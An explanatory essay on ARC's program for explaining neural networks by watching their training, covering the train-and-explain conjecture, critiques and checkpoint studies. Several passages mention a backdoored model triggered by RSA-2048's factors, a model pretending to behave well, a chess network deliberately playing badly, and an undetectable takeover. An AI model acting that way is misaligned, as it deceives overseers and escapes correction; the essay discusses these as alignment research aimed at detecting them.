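A glider in the Game of Life is a group of five live cells that re-forms every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. If two sensors were placed 25 cells apart along a diagonal of a large random grid, activity at the first would sometimes precede activity at the second by 100 steps, because gliders cross both. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* uses this kind of correlation to study how a search for reasons could find an object that does not appear in the rules.

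The rules take perhaps 200 bits to write down. A glider is small, but another correlation might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells, and explaining it would require working out how that pattern behaves. Explanations can therefore be arbitrarily larger than the model.

Christiano's repair is to count the computation needed to run the model as well as the computation needed to find it. Gliders produce a noticeable correlation only if the grid is large enough for them to appear often by chance. If each cell starts alive with probability one half, about one in 2 million 5-by-5 blocks contains a glider with an empty border. A simulation needs millions of cells to include a few of these, and a search through random blocks would find one with similar effort. A specific pattern of 250 cells would need a random grid of roughly 10^75 cells to appear, so it could hardly matter in any simulation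 that people can run.

The revised conjecture is that finding an explanation takes no more compute than finding and running the model. This revision still depends heavily on the scoring rule, because a search that finds a glider also finds millions of patterns that explain nothing, and it has to tell them apart using little compute. If testing each pattern took a complete simulation, the search would take millions of times as much compute as the model. Christiano wrote in 2022 that he had found no clear counterexample to the conjecture but had no strong argument that it holds in the worst case.

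### An explainer for every training procedure

ARC gave the idea a more exact form in *Competing with sampling* (2025). The statement has four components:

- A network with weights θ takes an input in two parts, a question *c* and random bits *x*. Let A(*c*, *s*) be its average output over all *x*, and V(*c*, *s*) the variance of that output, when training used the seed *s*.
- A training procedure T turns the seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, into weights θ = T(*s*).
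- An explainer E receives the same seed and produces an explanation π = E(*s*).
- An estimator G receives the weights, the explanation, the question and a tolerance ε, and estimates A(*c*, *s*).

The "train and explain" conjecture holds that every architecture has an estimator G such that, for every training procedure T, there is an explainer E whose running time is at most a constant multiple of T's and for which

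avg[(G(T(*s*), E(*s*), *c*, ε) − A(*c*, *s*))²] ≤ ε² × avg[V(*c*, *s*)].

The averages are over random questions and seeds. The right-hand side is the squared error expected from running the network on 1/ε² random inputs, and G may take about as long as those runs. In short, an estimator with a good explanation should do at least as well as sampling. Wu and colleagues credit Eric Neyman and colleagues with the broader conjecture that mechanistic estimates can match any other method of estimation.

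G must also be mechanistic, a term ARC does not formally define. Suppose a crude analysis predicts an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs that G tries. Someone relying on sampling would conclude that the average is about 1. A mechanistic estimator may count only those 100 inputs, so for inputs of *n* bits it returns 100/2^*n* until it has an explanation that supports predicting the same output on other inputs.

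A small circuit shows what an explanation might contain. In "(*a* and *b*) and (*b* and *c*)", where each switch is on half the time, each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so an estimator that treats the brackets as independent gets 1/16. The right answer is 1/8 because *b* appears in both brackets, and that fact is all the explanation has to include.

The question *c* prevents cheating. Without it, the explainer could write down the correct average and the estimator could copy it. Because *c* is random and the explainer doesn't know it in advance, the explanation has to be useful for more than one question.

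An estimator that only matched sampling would not be enough to find disasters too rare to show up in samples. But ARC expects an estimator that matches sampling in the worst case to do much better than sampling when a network has a lot of structure. For example, a disaster might require three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The combined probability is 10^−18, so direct sampling would need about 10^18 samples to estimate it, but someone who knew about the three conditions could do so with around 3 million.

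These explanations could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. They would still count as readable by the standard used so far, which allows an automatic procedure to do the reading. ARC would accept an explainer that took as long as the training itself, because doubling the total time would be a small sacrifice to avoid a catastrophe.

### Watching an obfuscator at work

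Michael Winer, who wrote ARC's research overview, proposes watching training because iO could make finished weights hopeless to analyze in the worst case. An explainer would record each fact as the model learns it, such as that a chemical improves refrigerators but damages the ozone layer, or which moves to play in certain Go positions. He thinks extracting all such facts from the finished model would be infeasible, but collecting them during training would probably be feasible.

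The conjecture covers "every training procedure", including one that first trains a readable network P and then obfuscates it using random bits from the seed. The explainer also has the seed, so it can repeat the training, stop before the obfuscation and hand over P, along with whatever it learned by watching P develop. The example is artificial, but it shows why a complete record can be much more useful than the weights alone. This defense against obfuscation fails if the record leaves out the stage that matters, whether by accident or because somebody removed it.

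A record can contain facts that nobody could confirm from the result. For example, a procedure might generate random networks until it finds one whose average output is unusually high by chance. The explainer sees the search and reports that the high average is due to chance. The estimator has to rely on this report without verifying it, because the weights contain no short proof of it. ARC accepts this because its conjecture concerns the accuracy of the final estimate.

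Watching training doesn't remove obfuscation in sense (b), where a computation is infeasible to invert. ARC gives the example of a model that behaves catastrophically when it is given the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. No record of training would reveal the factors. But an explanation could show that the model multiplies two numbers, compares the result with RSA-2048 and behaves catastrophically if they match. Developers could then train the behavior away even though they couldn't trigger it.

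ARC also hopes to explain AlphaZero with a series of programs that range from short and slow to long and fast. For chess, the shortest program replays about 44 million training games to produce the weights. The longest contains the finished weights and prints them immediately. A program in between starts from a stored copy of the weights from halfway through training and runs the remaining half.

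That program doesn't help a reader, because the halfway weights are as opaque as the final ones. A useful program would have to be much shorter than the weights and run much faster than the training. It might do this by stating something the network had learned about chess and rebuilding some of the weights from it. *Competing with sampling* describes a similar plan, in which the explainer would look for a short program that quickly rebuilds the weights, and the estimator would treat whatever could not be shortened further as random. The post calls it "unclear" whether an explainer would have time to find the short program during training.

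ARC doesn't think this plan works quite as stated, because a network might apply a one-way function to its own weights and use the results instead of the weights. The explainer would then need to compress those results rather than the stored weights, so it also has to know which numbers to explain.

### What ARC can prove so far

ARC compares its program to a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, so estimates for random networks are the base case. The inductive step would be a method for updating the explanation each time training changes the weights. The table shows which cases ARC has solved.

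| Setting | State |
|---|---|
| The chance that a random direction lies on the positive side of many random planes | Solved |
| The chance that random switch settings satisfy a random logical formula | Solved |
| Wide networks with random weights and a fixed number of layers | Solved |
| Random networks whose depth grows in proportion to their width | Open |
| Random recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights at every step | Open |
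| Two layers, with a very wide random first layer and a trained second layer | Partly solved |
| Deep networks with every layer trained | Open |

ARC has made progress with gradient descent only in the two-layer case. The method for random networks ignores the most complicated statistics because they are small, but training can produce a second layer that adds up many of these small effects until they dominate. ARC therefore approximates the network's output, before the final activation function, with a polynomial in the inputs. A series of tables holds the polynomial's coefficients, and an infinite sum of products of these tables gives the statistics that the estimator needs.

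If the hidden layer is wide enough, the tables fit into the explanation, and ARC believes an explainer could learn them while gradient descent runs. Brute force works for the infinite sum when the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, but for layers that are merely large, ARC was still looking for an efficient way to identify the terms that matter.

Even a full solution to this problem would explain little about how large networks develop. The first layer stays random, so training only changes how the network combines features that already exist. In a deep network, the layers change together, and later layers learn to use features that earlier layers are still forming. AIcrowd, which runs the estimation contest with ARC, calls methods for trained networks "remarkably hard" in its announcement. In mid-November 2026, ARC's list of posts contained no solution for a fully trained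 deep network.

Recurrent networks may be the most informative open case. They reuse the same weights, so they can in principle carry out any computation, and even random ones can contain interesting structure by chance. ARC thinks a method for random recurrent networks might be major progress toward a general solution.

Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, divides its program into two bets in *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026). The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. He argues that mathematicians and physicists have eventually understood essentially every surprising result they have met in a computation. The second bet is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it, which he gives less than even odds. He puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time at about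 10 percent. In a reply to a reader, he adds that ARC's methods "can't yet succeed even for the simplest networks" that training produces.

The history of mathematics supports the first bet better than the second. People often find an explanation eventually, but the train-and-explain conjecture requires finding one with about as much computation as the training took. In 2025, David Matolcsi, who had worked at ARC until that January, offered the Hadamard conjecture as a possible counterexample to the first bet. The conjecture is that for every size divisible by four, there is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Matolcsi wrote that mathematicians overwhelmingly expected this to be true, yet ARC's researchers had found no simple reason for it.

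### Facts with no reason inside the network

Matolcsi's broader criticism, which ARC shared with its readers in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, is about what an explainer should try to explain. A language model that reads "Barack" predicts "Obama". The reasons for this pairing lie in American political history and aren't contained in the network, so an explainer has to accept the pairing, without explanation, as a fact about the training text.

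But if an explanation can include any brute facts at all, one of them could be "this model behaves well whenever someone asks it to". That would describe the model's behavior on every test without showing whether the model was pretending. Matolcsi saw no principled way to separate acceptable brute facts from ones like this.

He also asked how an explainer should divide its effort. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has not learned any connection between the two. An explainer that got a better score for deeper explanations might use its time to rediscover Newton's theory of gravity. This could take far more computation than training did, and the explainer might run out of time before it reached the part of the network that produced the deception.

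ARC's earlier position was open to this criticism. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* accepted that some regularities might have no explanation even in a system with exact rules, and gave the relative value of a queen and a pawn in chess as an example. If the queen's value can lack an explanation, it is hard to say why a model's honesty must have one.

In 2026, a researcher who had recently returned to ARC replied in the comments on Matolcsi's essay that ARC no longer treats the queen's value as a brute fact. It now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system. For example, given a chess network and a fixed opponent, an estimator should be able to calculate how much losing a queen lowers the chance of winning, and be more accurate than a set of test games. ARC would accept brute facts only for data from the outside world.

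Among those facts, the explainer should prefer simple ones. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" corresponds to a tiny part of a model's parameters. The claim "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, because stating it requires specifying the model. An explainer that prefers simple facts would therefore accept the first and look for something simpler that explains the second.

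The same reply largely drops the problem of dividing up effort. ARC now wants one explanation of the whole network instead of a separate explanation for each behavior. For a network with a trillion parameters, the explanation would also have about a trillion. It would leave out accidental details with no structure, and the estimator would work those out as it spent more time on a question. A very specific question that takes *n* bits to state might need about *n* more bits of advice.

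This answers Matolcsi's dilemma about chess and honesty, but makes the task harder, because an explainer must now account for everything the network computes, however irrelevant it seems. The reply also concedes that someone still has to choose which facts about the data to model. ARC hopes that learning everything about the data that helps predict the network's loss will cover whatever the network could have learned from the data. Nobody has tested this, and ARC plans to wait until it can explain networks in settings with exact rules before doing so.

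The change does make failure easier to recognize. ARC could previously classify an awkward result as a brute fact, so critics had no clear way to show that an explanation was incomplete. Now, if an estimator does worse than sampling on a chess network with a fixed opponent, the explanation is incomplete. Matolcsi put the chance of the full plan working at about zero and reported that his former colleagues usually said 10 to 20 percent.

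### Following a network through its checkpoints

A more modest version of the defense requires no new mathematics. In 2019, the neuroscientists Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording argued that a network that learns to recognize objects can be defined in fewer than 100 lines of code, which are far easier to understand than the millions of weights in the trained network. They suggested that the rules by which brains develop and learn may also be easier to understand than the brains they produce.

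The training recipe explains well why a network can recognize objects at all, but it is a poor guide to what a particular network will do with an unusual picture. With different starting weights, the same recipe can produce networks that do modular addition by different algorithms, such as the Clock or the Pizza. Someone who knew the recipe would still have to examine the trained network, or the course of its training, to know how it works.

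Researchers study how a network changes during training by saving copies of its weights, called checkpoints. The Pythia family of language models, which Stella Biderman and colleagues released in 2023, comes with 154 checkpoints for each model. Anyone can download them and look for when an ability or mechanism appeared.

The clearest case is the network that learned to add modulo 113. Neel Nanda and colleagues went back through its training with measures based on the circles they had found in the finished weights. The network memorized the answers in the first 1,400 or so passes through its training examples. It then gradually built the trigonometric method until about pass 9,400, but still failed on new problems. It started to get new problems right only during the next few thousand passes, when weight decay removed the memorized answers. A person who tested only its answers would have seen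 a sudden leap, even though the weights had been changing steadily for thousands of passes.

That supports the claim that training builds in small steps, even when behavior changes abruptly. The evidence from larger models is similar but less complete. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues studied induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. Models probably use them to predict "Sally" after the second "Aunt". In the models they studied, induction heads formed early in training, within a window of about 2.5 billion tokens, and the models became much better at using earlier text at the same time.

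Researchers who watch training can also intervene in it. Angelica Chen and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. Some of its attention heads learned to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object, during a short stretch of training when the loss fell steeply. When the researchers changed the training to prevent this, the model did not develop its usual grammatical ability. Suppressing the links only briefly produced a better model than not suppressing them at all. The finished weights don't show what would have happened under different training, so nobody could have learned this from them.

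Explanations may also change less during training than the weights do. In 2024, Curt Tigges and colleagues traced the mechanisms for several simple tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The attention heads that did a job sometimes changed, but the overall method usually stayed the same. An explainer that described the method would have had far less to correct than one that named the heads.

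All this work started from structure that researchers already understood, which limits what it shows about obfuscation. Nanda and colleagues used their understanding of the finished network to interpret the checkpoints. Olsson and colleagues likewise knew what an induction head does before they looked for the moment it formed. ARC needs a training record that yields an explanation even when nobody can read the final weights. Checkpoint studies show that people can trace how readable structure formed, but not yet that doing so would help explain structure nobody can read.

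Checkpoints are also far apart. Pythia's regular ones come every 1,000 steps, and in each interval the model trains on about 2 billion tokens, nearly as many as it took for the induction heads to form. Saving the weights of the largest, 12-billion-parameter model after each of the 143,000 steps would take about 3.4 million gigabytes.

### What a complete record leaves to be done

Keeping only the training code, the data and the seed takes much less storage than saving the weights at every step. If the computation is exactly repeatable, these are enough to regenerate any intermediate set of weights. This record is complete but, like the other short recipes for trained networks, it does not explain anything by itself.

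An explainer adds almost nothing to the description length of such a record, because its output follows from the record and the explainer's own code. The record already determines the answer to every question about the network, just as the rules of chess determine the best first move, but finding those answers can take a lot of computation. An explanation would make some of them easier to find, because the explainer has already done part of that computation.

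ARC's conjecture therefore provides a reasonable test of when a record has become an explanation. A record passes if the estimator is as accurate as sampling on a question that the explainer did not know in advance, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. A collection of checkpoints fails this test. The note about the shared switch *b* passes for its small circuit, but ARC has nothing that passes for a large trained network.

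An explanation could pass the test without containing anything a person would recognize. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano considers a chess network that sometimes decides not to play well. The explanation would never describe the network as having stopped trying, but it would have to include whatever makes the network lose, so the estimated chance of winning would be lower in those games. For a model that might try to seize power, one would estimate the chance that an investigation would find something horribly wrong. Christiano admits that this would miss a takeover so thorough that no investigation could detect it.

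The plan also assumes that someone watches training from the beginning. Matolcsi points out that a developer may keep adapting a base model from years earlier instead of training new models from scratch. Recomputing the early training would require the original data, code and random seeds, and a computation that repeats exactly. Without them, the explainer would start with a large trained network and no explanation of it, which is the problem that watching was meant to avoid. As Matolcsi understood it, ARC's position was that this could make the plan fail, and that ARC might have to ask the developer to train a new model from scratch.
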